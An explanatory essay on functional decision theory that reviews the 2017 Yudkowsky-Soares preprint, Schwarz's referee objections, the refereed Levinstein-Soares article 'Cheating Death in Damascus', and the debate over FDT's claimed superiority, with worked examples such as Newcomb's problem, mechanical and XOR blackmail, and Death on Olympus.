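In the printed version of this calculation, the expression to be maximised mistakenly includes the observation that box B is full, which the equation for FDT omits. If the agent conditioned on that observation in the ordinary way, she would take both boxes. The calculation that follows leaves the observation out, and so reaches the answer the authors intend.

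### A supposition that cannot be true

Suppose the equation yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A function's output for a given input is logically necessary, so no possible world contains a different output for the same P, G and x, just as none contains a different sum for 6288 + 1048. But to discover that one-boxing is best, the agent has to work out what would happen if the function returned "both boxes". She has to reason from a counterpossible for every option except the one she will choose.

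Yudkowsky and Soares do not have a general theory of how to adjust P to represent a situation where a given logical sentence holds. They first write the rule with an operator called "true" that would do this, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define it, and use Pearl's do instead. That requires a graph, which they draw by hand for each problem. In Newcomb's problem they place the predictor's forecast downstream of the decision function, and in the smoking lesion problem they don't place cancer downstream of it. Once the graph is drawn, the calculation is routine. But drawing it requires already deciding what an agent should treat as depending on her decision, which is what a defender of CDT disputes.

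Pearl gave an account of how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. No such account existed for logical dependence, and the authors call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They do not know whether Pearl's framework can handle logical dependence. In a footnote they describe an alternative that some of their colleagues favour, in which the agent conditions on "my function outputs a" in the style of EDT. Dai prefers a similar approach. Conditioning in this way needs probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, which the authors had no formal definition for.

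They also considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?", which is a possible supposition. This fails because the predictor has studied the function the agent really uses. For the forecast to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though that function behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

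Schwarz proposes a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so the agent is not supposing anything impossible. He guesses that the authors have a reason for holding fixed that the agent follows FDT, but they do not give it. The reason may be the twin prisoner's dilemma, where a supposition about the agent alone does not obviously imply anything about her twin, but a supposition about the function they share does.

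Yudkowsky and Soares defend counterpossibles by arguing that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who understands FDT is almost certain that she will take one box and must still suppose otherwise. A proved theorem is a closer comparison. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose there is a largest prime derive a contradiction and stop. Since everything follows from a contradiction, an agent who reasoned this way could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million.

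MIRI had anticipated this in a note to the announcement. It conceded that, in classical logic, a false conjecture implies every proposition, but observed that mathematicians still reason about such cases without concluding that every proposition is true. This seems right as a description of mathematical practice, but it does not provide a rule for which consequences to keep, and MIRI says in the same note that the formal problem is unsolved.

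The lack of a rule causes trouble even within the paper. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed her outputs for other problems. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. In the transparent Newcomb calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's choice on seeing an empty box while varying her choice on seeing a full one. In their conclusion, they instead let one decision vary with another. An agent would gain $1,000,000 in utility from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and she values skipping a visit at $1,000. They argue that she should go today because this week's decision resembles next week's, so if she goes now she should expect to keep going. Both treatments are reasonable, but they require different graphs, and the equation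 does not determine which decisions are similar enough to link.

### Mechanical blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein described this problem in 2015, and the 2017 paper uses it as its last detailed example. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours will stop it. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received the blackmail letter that the program sends automatically.

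Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. A follower of FDT decides by setting the variable for her output on receiving the letter. If that output is "pay", the blackmailer will start the program and the agent will lose $1,000. If it is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly will leave her alone.

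Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a predictor who makes mistakes, wrongly expecting a refuser to pay with probability e. Refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and paying always costs $1,000, so the agent should refuse if e is below 0.1%. They give one example on each side of this threshold, but the second contains an error.

| Chance of error | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of paying | Better output |
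|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.011% (as printed) | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% (probably intended) | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

The paper has the agent paying when the chance of error is 0.011%. By the paper's own method she should refuse, since the expected loss is only $110. The intended figure is almost certainly 0.11%. Earlier, the paper also wrongly values one-boxing at $999,000 for a follower of EDT, when its probabilities give $990,000. Neither mistake affects the argument, but a writer who copies the 0.011% will describe an agent who pays a more accurate blackmailer and refuses a less accurate one.

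At an error rate of 0.09%, an agent who follows FDT refuses to pay even after she receives the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Schwarz finds this insane. In his version, a single payment of $1 will prevent ruin, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. She has already been blackmailed, even if people who refuse may seldom be. He concedes that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. If ruin costs $1,000,000, as in the paper, his example also requires a blackmailer whose chance of error is below one in a million, because otherwise a follower of FDT would pay the $1.

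Defenders answered Schwarz in January 2019 in a LessWrong thread, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One wrote that his case was logically inconsistent, because if the blackmailer acts only on a correct prediction of payment, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter. That holds for a perfect predictor, but Schwarz had specified a fallible one, and another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares also tell the agent to refuse in that case. The first defender then accepted that other versions were possible, and added that an agent following FDT will pay if the blackmail doesn't depend on her policy. This fits the equation, since the blackmailer's decision is then not downstream of her output.

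A commenter called dxu gave a more ambitious reply. Imagine that Omega predicts who would win a chess game between you and Garry Kasparov and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would. The payment depends on a game that is never played. Dxu argued that, in the same way, someone who seems to be facing a blackmailer may be only the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is predicting. If she refuses, she is probably that hypothetical person, and her refusal protects the real one.

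The chess example shows that an outcome can depend on what someone would have done, but the further step is harder to accept. Another participant objected that a blackmailer could predict a victim's response from body language, without creating a conscious copy who might wonder whether she was real. If there were such copies, a follower of CDT would sometimes refuse too, because she might be the copy, and her refusal would then cause the real person to escape blackmail. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu meant but found no argument that it should affect a rational choice.

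### Two readings of "if"

Schwarz's first objection in his referee's report is that the paper switches between two things the agent could imagine, what would happen if she performed act A and what would be the case if FDT output A. Suppose she sees that box B is empty in the transparent problem. On the normal English reading, if she took only that box, she would get an empty box, but the paper is often written as though she would get a million. Schwarz allows for a "backtracking" reading that makes this true, on which a different choice implies a different past, but he thinks it is much less natural when the predictor is less reliable.

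The arXiv text has the same fault. Its general formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome in a hypothetical scenario "where the action a is executed". The paper presents EDT, CDT and FDT as three interpretations of this formula, but a few pages later its equation for FDT uses the second reading, in which the agent varies the function's output. The two readings differ greatly in mechanical blackmail. With an error rate of 0.09%, an agent who supposes that her function outputs "refuse" gives 99.91% of the weight to scenarios in which no letter arrives and she has nothing to refuse.

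Schwarz recommended that the authors drop the claims about acts and define the value of A in a given problem by the supposition that FDT outputs A in that problem. The repair would be easy because the equation already has that form. But it would also remove their grounds for saying that FDT and CDT value acts in the same way, a claim they rely on when they borrow a theorem from James Joyce.

### The borrowed representation theorem

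Representation theorems in decision theory show, roughly, that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though she were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. They are one of the main arguments for expected utility theory. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce proved one general enough to cover both CDT and EDT. He leaves open the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that his theorem also applies to FDT, as a third such perspective. They quote Joyce at length but do not check his conditions one by one.

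Schwarz doubts that FDT meets the theorem's first two conditions. One is that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under the supposition, which requires that an agent who is certain of some claims also be certain of whatever they logically imply. An agent who supposes that FDT outputs A, when in fact it outputs B, is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that FDT does not output A, but she is supposing that it does, so her revised beliefs no longer form a classical probability function. The other condition is that supposing an act makes that act certain, and FDT violates it in the blackmail case.

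Nobody replying in the LessWrong thread discusses the theorem, but both points have possible answers. When an agent applies do to a network of variables, she gets a coherent distribution over them. The incoherence appears only if the network also contains the arithmetic that determines her function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares already allow her to be uncertain about arithmetic. On the second condition, they mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy. Supposing the policy "refuse if blackmailed" does make it certain that she has that policy, even if no letter comes. But Joyce's axioms concern an agent with coherent beliefs who chooses between acts. Someone would have to restate them for policies and for an agent with gaps in her logical knowledge, and then prove the theorem again. The 2017 paper contains no such proof, so its claim to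 a representation theorem for FDT is a conjecture.

### Predecessors and rivals

Schwarz also complained that the paper did not mention two close relatives of FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. This is only partly true of the arXiv version. Its references include a later article by Gauthier, "Assure and Threaten" (1994), and the papers by Meacham and Spohn on binding, but neither Fisher nor *Morals by Agreement*. Perhaps the draft Schwarz refereed had no reference to Gauthier, or perhaps he did not count this one. He had asked for an explanation of how FDT relates to the earlier proposals, which a reference alone does not provide. A reader of his post added John Leslie, who argued in *Mind* in 1991 that if you have an exact duplicate and kill a bird with a stone, you thereby ensure that your duplicate kills one too.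 Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. The arXiv references do not include his paper either.

In his report, Schwarz was harsher about the paper's criticisms of EDT and CDT, which he called largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, the authors hold that a follower of EDT who is certain that she will perform an act must perform it. Schwarz sees no reason to accept this, since many philosophers deny that the alternatives would have undefined expected utility. In the arXiv text, the claim follows from the authors' definition of EDT, which excludes any action with probability zero. The claim is therefore true of their version of EDT, but a defender of EDT can adopt a different version.

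He also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT over medical cases like the smoking lesion, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be very unusual. The arXiv text is more careful on this point than his report suggests. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", accept that followers of EDT can handle it, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. But their abstract lists it among the problems in which followers of FDT achieve more utility than followers of EDT. A writer who cites the abstract for that result is relying on an example that they reject about twenty pages later.

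## Cheating Death in Damascus: the article that passed journal review

The companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), is a refereed defence of functional decision theory. It appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* (volume 117, issue 5, pages 237–266). Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois.

By April 2017 Soares was answering an acquaintance's questions about the paper in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). He and Levinstein presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May, and MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* announced that the journal had accepted it. Two earlier versions of *Cheating Death in Damascus* are online, the workshop paper (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) and an anonymised draft, apparently later, with identifying citations blanked out.

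Because philosophers disagree so much about Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares base their case on other problems, where they expect readers to agree on the right answer. They argue that EDT gets some of these wrong, CDT gets others wrong, and FDT gets them all right. They say the errors arise because a follower of EDT pays attention to too many correlations between her act and the world, and a follower of CDT to too few.

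### Death in Damascus

The title problem comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). In the drafts' version, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She values her life at $1,000. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she and Death are in the same city. Death chose his destination yesterday by predicting her choice, and his predictions are perfect.

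Her choice does not cause Death's, so if she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as already settled. But her beliefs about where he is depend on what she expects to do. If she is sure she will stay, she is sure Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. Once she is sure she will flee, staying looks better.

James Joyce proposed a way out in 2012, in which the agent keeps revising her beliefs as she deliberates. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Since fleeing looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She then recalculates. If p is her probability of staying, she stops when the two options are worth the same:

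1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, so p = 0.5005.

At this point each option seems to be worth $499.50, although she knows she will die whichever she takes. Joyce allows her to choose either, so she may end up paying a dollar to die in Aleppo. A follower of FDT reasons that if her decision algorithm had a different output, Death's prediction would be different too. She would therefore die either way, and fleeing would also lose her $1, so she stays.

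In Arif Ahmed's Random Coin problem (2014), the agent stands to lose more than a dollar. Fleeing is now free, and she can pay $1 for a coin that Death cannot predict, which she tosses to decide where to go. Buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A follower of CDT accepts this figure, but she thinks Death must be in one city or the other, so at least one of the two options, staying or fleeing, must be worth $500 or more. She therefore declines the coin and dies. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even a committed causal theorist would turn it down. They concede in a footnote that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they need a case that covers every standard version.

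### An act that CDT can never recommend

In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs in dollars are:

| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
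| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

The agent does worse on Olympus than in either city wherever Death is, so the cities *dominate* Olympus. A follower of CDT never chooses a dominated act, so she goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. A follower of FDT reasons that Death will be wherever her algorithm sends her, compares payoffs of 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, and climbs Olympus. If Death is instead right with probability q whatever she chooses, climbing is worth 500q − (1 − q) and going to a city is worth 1,000(1 − q), so she should still climb whenever q is above about 67%.

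A causal theorist can accept every number in the table and still deny that the climber chose well, on the grounds that Death was already on Olympus and she would have got $1,000 in either city. Levinstein and Soares reply that if she had gone to Aleppo, Death would have been there too. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and the same question divides them over Newcomb's problem.

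The new case is less independent of Newcomb's problem than "Cheating Death in Damascus" suggests. The anonymised draft says that Newcomb's problem cannot settle the debate because intuitions about it are so divided, while its own cases have "relatively unambiguously correct verdicts". But in both problems a predictor has already acted, and one option turns out worse than another whatever the predictor did. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance has the same reason to stay off the mountain. The example may still persuade people who had no firm view about the boxes, because the downside of following CDT is so stark.

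An EDT agent climbs too, since climbing is strong evidence that Death will be on Olympus. "Cheating Death in Damascus" therefore needs a different problem to distinguish FDT from EDT.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein had described XOR blackmail in 2015. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

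- she has no termites and would pay;
- she has termites and would not pay.

The letter explains all this. She has just received it.

A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. Levinstein and Soares object that paying does nothing about termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because neither what the agent does nor what her algorithm outputs affects whether the house is infested.

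Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is always right. Compare 10,000 owners who would refuse with 10,000 who would pay:

| Owners who would | 100 with termites | 9,900 without termites | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Get the letter, lose $1,000,000 each | Get no letter, lose nothing | $100,000,000 |
| Pay | Get no letter, lose $1,000,000 each | Get the letter, lose $1,000 each | $109,900,000 |

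Being willing to pay changes who gets letters and costs an average of $990 per owner. The anonymised draft's equations for this comparison give a slightly different result. With the same 1% chance of termites, they put the average loss at $10,000 for refusing, which agrees with the table, but at $11,000 for paying instead of $10,990, because they include the $1,000 payment even when no letter arrives. Schwarz found a similar confusion in the preprint between performing an act and having an algorithm that would output it. The discrepancy here does not affect the verdict.

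An evidential theorist would deny that an owner who received a letter should care about owners who never got one. Among owners who received one, those who paid lost $1,000 each and those who refused lost $1,000,000 each. The theorist would also object to calling the correlation between paying and having no termites "spurious". Everyone agrees that paying does not cause the house to be free of termites, but the theorist thinks an act can be worth choosing without causing a good outcome.

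She could also apply EDT's rule to policies. Before any letter comes, the expected loss is $10,000 given a policy of refusing and $10,990 given a policy of paying, so an "updateless" follower of EDT refuses. XOR blackmail therefore counts against EDT only if the agent updates on the letter before choosing.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" uses this case instead of the smoking lesion partly to avoid the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. A smoker can notice her craving, and once she does, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. The homeowner has no similar feeling from which she could learn whether she has termites.

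### A case against FDT

In the drafts, Levinstein and Soares also discuss an alleged counterexample to their own theory, Joyce's Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her country, missing is worth -30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, and every shot misses. Ten percent of people without it shoot, and every shot hits.

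On Joyce's version of CDT, the agent deliberates until shooting and not shooting are worth the same, which happens when her probability of having the lesion is 25% (0.25 × −30 + 0.75 × 10 = 0). The drafts infer that followers of CDT shoot with probability 25% however strong the correlation is. This is a mistake, because 25% is her probability of having the lesion, which equals her probability of shooting only when the correlation is nearly perfect. With Joyce's percentages, the two options tie when her probability of shooting is about 32%.

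The obvious way to model the case for FDT would be to draw an arrow from the lesion to the output of the agent's decision algorithm. Levinstein and Soares rule this out, because FDT is a fixed mathematical function and a lesion cannot change what a function returns for a given input. The lesion has to affect her behaviour by some other route. They suggest that with probability y people shoot or abstain automatically, and otherwise do what FDT recommends. The theory's recommendation matters only for the others, 20% of whom have the lesion, so recommending "shoot" adds

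(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2(1 − y).

This is positive whenever the theory has any influence, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but Levinstein and Soares attribute this to the automatic shooters, whom no decision theory could help. The reply is reasonable, although defenders of CDT have long said something similar about rich one-boxers, that a theory is not to blame for results an agent's decision does not control. Levinstein and Soares also admit that other ways of filling in the story may have different correct answers. As in the preprint, the answer depends heavily on how one draws the graph.

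"Cheating Death in Damascus" discusses Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) more briefly. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to kill them, but she is quite sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she would rather live among psychopaths than die. On Joyce's version of CDT, she very probably won't press it. On FDT, she never presses it, because being a psychopath consists partly in being disposed to do such things. This assumes that her decision algorithm determines whether she is a psychopath. If psychopathy instead affected her actions without going through her reasoning, the case would have to be modelled like Murder Lesion.

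### From the drafts to the journal

The two drafts differ most in how they treat predictors. In the workshop paper, Soares and Levinstein write that an accurate predictor must run an algorithm that correlates closely with the agent's, and that Death runs a copy or near-copy of the agent's decision procedure. In the anonymised draft, Death may simply look the agent up in an appointment book, and they assume that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm in some way. They add an example where it does not, in which the predictor in Newcomb's problem goes only by eye colour and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing only when the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, so it is a mistake to cite the article for the claim that FDT always recommends it.

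Both drafts have the same abstract, which differs from the published one in two places. In the drafts, EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples", and the published abstract omits the word "fatal". It also omits the draft abstract's last sentence, a concession that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

The admission seems to remain in the body of the article. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, quotes the 2020 article as conceding that for FDT to succeed "a more worked out theory" of counterpossibles "is necessary". The same words appear in both drafts. So it would be wrong to infer from the published abstract that Levinstein and Soares had solved the problem. It would also be wrong to say that referees made them drop the word "fatal", since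 the change could just as well have come from an editor or from Levinstein and Soares themselves.

### What the acceptance shows

*The Journal of Philosophy* is a leading journal, and its acceptance of the article means its editors found the case for FDT worth publishing and debating. Acceptance does not make the case a proof, and the drafts contain definitions, an equation, worked examples and informal arguments, but no theorem. Acceptance also does not show that other decision theorists, or even the referees, agree with the article's conclusions.

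People easily confuse the article with the 2017 preprint, because both introduce FDT and Soares is an author of each. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Schwarz as a referee of "the FDT paper", which could mean either one. He refereed the one by Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | The preprint | The article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Functional Decision Theory* | *Cheating Death in Damascus* |
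| Authors, in order | Yudkowsky and Soares | Levinstein and Soares |
| Dates | October 2017, revised May 2018 | Workshop May 2017, journal May 2020 |
| Refereed publication | No; a journal rejected it | Yes, *The Journal of Philosophy* |

"Cheating Death in Damascus" is the article on FDT that passed peer review, so it is a mistake to cite the preprint as proof that FDT passed peer review, or to claim that FDT never has. One library record with the journal article's identifier lists the authors as Soares and Levinstein, which is the order on the workshop paper, but the journal lists Levinstein first. In his CV, Levinstein (2023) dates the article to 2020 and gives the same volume and pages as the journal.

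### How many academics accept it?

In a recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero". The essay originally put the number at one, counting Levinstein, but the blogger later added a note that Levinstein does not accept the theory. The blogger does not cite a survey or explain how he or she learned Levinstein's view. An undated profile from the University of Illinois describes Levinstein as a proponent of FDT "on some days", which fits someone who finds the theory worth defending but is not fully convinced.

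The claim that FDT has no academic defender is ambiguous. An academic philosopher helped write a refereed defence of it, but he may have done so without accepting the theory. The number of defenders also depends on who qualifies as an expert. One commenter on the essay's LessWrong cross-post objected that many accomplished philosophers now work in industry and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. The commenter named none of them, so the objection is no better supported than the claim it disputes.

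### Replies from critics

William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019. He aimed it mainly at the preprint, though he had also read a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. One of his complaints is that a follower of FDT takes both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing is supposed to be a main attraction of the theory. Levinstein and Soares accept two-boxing for one kind of predictor in their eye-colour example. They would presumably dispute that FDT recommends it in most versions. Whether it does depends on how predictors usually work.

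Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point about similarity. A realistic predictor does not run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, so a follower of FDT has to know how the predictor's algorithm would differ if hers did. If she judges this by how closely their outputs correlate, FDT turns into updateless EDT, and she will avoid cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem. Otherwise she needs some other measure of similarity, and the essay argues that there is none. The drafts offer no such measure and acknowledge that one is needed.

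A commenter on the cross-post suggested using proof instead. Suppose an agent's twin runs the same program, translated into a language that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent can prove that the translation never changes what a program does, so if her program cooperates, her twin's does too. This approach works for exact translations but doesn't help with a predictor who has only a rough impression of her.

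Kocurek's paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, is more constructive. He is a causal theorist and rejects FDT's verdicts, but he grants them for the sake of argument and asks whether FDT really needs counterpossibles. He points out that "my decision algorithm" can mean two things. If it means the particular function the agent actually uses, it is impossible for it to give a different output. If it means whichever function she uses in the imagined situation, a different output is possible, because she could have used a different function. Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough to yield one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion problem and staying put in Death in Damascus. His proposal is close to Schwarz's, and the twin prisoner's dilemma is a difficulty for both.

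On Kocurek's account, an agent has to make the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she would still be using the same function even if its output had been different. People rarely know their own decision procedures that well. A program that can read its own source code might, and Kocurek notes that such agents were the original motivation for FDT.

For those agents, Kocurek offers a partial answer to Schwarz's worry that supposing something impossible breaks the rules of probability. When a theorist writes down those rules, words such as "not" have their ordinary logical meaning, but an agent entertaining an impossible supposition may use them differently. If the theorist keeps separate symbols for the two uses, the agent can be certain of what she calls "A and not-A" while her probabilities, described in the theorist's terms, still obey the rules. On this view, she evaluates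 a counterpossible by considering other ways of interpreting its terms. Kocurek admits that this theory is still incomplete, because there are vastly many reinterpretations and an agent considers only a few reasonable.

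## The claim that functional decision theory is proven superior

Yudkowsky and Soares did not prove that functional decision theory does better than its rivals, and they say so at the end of their 2017 preprint. They use much stronger language earlier in the paper, and a writer who quotes only the earlier passages can make an informal argument look like a theorem.

### The paper's own wording

These are the main statements in the second arXiv version, in order.

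| Place | Wording |
|---|---|
| Overview | Where agents predict each other's decisions, FDT "outperforms both CDT and EDT" |
| Discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker | "a strictly superior decision theory on the metric of utility" |
| Discussion of fair problems | FDT "does appear to be superior to CDT and EDT" |
| End of the same discussion | A follower of FDT has "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters" |
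| Conclusion | "an informal case for FDT's superiority" |
| Conclusion | "We do not yet know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories" |

Yudkowsky and Soares have the same evidence for every statement in the table. In the overview they promise to demonstrate FDT's advantage on a handful of problems, and in the conclusion they say their case rests on particular well-known ones. The phrase about a strictly superior theory follows an "if". The line about the optimal predisposition is unhedged, but it expands on a sentence containing the words "we claim". After the last statement, they add that they do not know what optimality formally consists in, so they could not have proved that FDT is optimal.

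Schwarz quotes a firmer claim from the draft he refereed, that in all fair problems "FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT (and often better)". In the second arXiv version, the authors say only that FDT appears superior and that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses. Failing to find a counterexample is a reason to conjecture that there isn't one, but it doesn't prove it. Anyone who quotes the firmer claim should attribute it to the refereed draft, as reported by Schwarz.

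### No theory wins every problem

No decision theory does at least as well as every rival on every problem. For any theory T, including FDT, and any rival theory R, suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows R and nothing to anyone else. Followers of T get nothing, whatever they choose afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and write that "dominance of that form is impossible".

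Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem is rigged against it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by contrasting it with a predictor who rewards people for choosing alphabetically, an example like the one in Yudkowsky's 2010 report. That predictor responds to how people reach their decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects them to decide, so someone who predictably took one box out of superstition would also get the million dollars. This is a real difference, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to define a class of fair problems on which they think FDT does best.

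### Why fairness does not yet give a theorem

The paper informally defines a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares call confused but still cite in their abstract, fails the first part. They point out that if everyone around the agent followed EDT as she does, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can hold only if the people around her decide differently and she doesn't know it. In their words, her probability distribution "lies to her". The problem is therefore unfair by their definition and cannot support a claim about fair problems.

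The second part relies on the word "depends", and Schwarz asks what kind of dependence the authors mean. If they mean evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends not only on what the agent does but also on what is in the opaque box, which she doesn't control. The problem counts as fair only if the contents depend on her decision in FDT's sense. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not in all, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

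Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about dominance. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing if we hold the prediction fixed, but switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off if we hold fixed the link between prediction and choice. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance and that none is a neutral test. Schwarz's objection suggests that the same is true of fairness.

A footnote in the paper itself describes another difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the paper's example of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. For example, suppose there are two buttons, and a visitor gets $100 for pressing the one that the copy doesn't press. If the copy presses the left-hand button, any other visitor can get the $100 by pressing the right-hand one. But Fiona reasons exactly as her copy does, so she presses the left-hand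 button and gets nothing.

The payment in this game depends only on which button a visitor presses, so the game seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, yet FDT loses. Yudkowsky and Soares call the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a matching game against a copy of Carl. But they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, or to tell whether a matching problem exists. Until someone supplies such a method, the claim that FDT does best in fair problems has an exception that the definition does not cover.

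### What a theorem would have to specify

A theorem would have to specify exactly which problems it covers, including whether agents can randomise and who else is involved. If Fiona and her copy could each toss a coin, they would press different buttons half the time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If everyone knows that all ten follow FDT, they all vote, and each gains $999,000. If everyone knows that all ten follow CDT, nobody votes unless they are already convinced that the others will. One FDT follower among nine CDT followers who abstain gains nothing by following FDT.

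A theorem would also need an exact version of FDT. The equation in the 2017 paper needs a graph that the agent must supply, so the problem alone does not determine what FDT recommends. The authors' preferred version, in which the agent chooses a policy, also gives different answers in some problems with several agents. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, explained some of this vagueness in a comment on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. As he understood it, FDT was meant as an umbrella term for decision theories in MIRI's style and was partly vague by design. (The comment is unsigned in some copies, but the writer mentions having commented on a draft, and MacAskill credits Demski with those comments.) A proof would have to be about one of the theories under that umbrella term.

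The most contentious requirement is a measure of performance. Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them. A follower of FDT pays. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, the two dispositions compare like this:

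| Point of evaluation | Agent who would pay | Agent who would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the driver decides | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| After reaching the city | −$1,000 | $0 |

The first row favours FDT and the second favours CDT and EDT, and the arithmetic is right in both. Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT fare much better than those who follow FDT. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. He agrees that this matters to an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks a decision theory is somewhat better tested by how it performs across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, and he admits that he cannot prove this.

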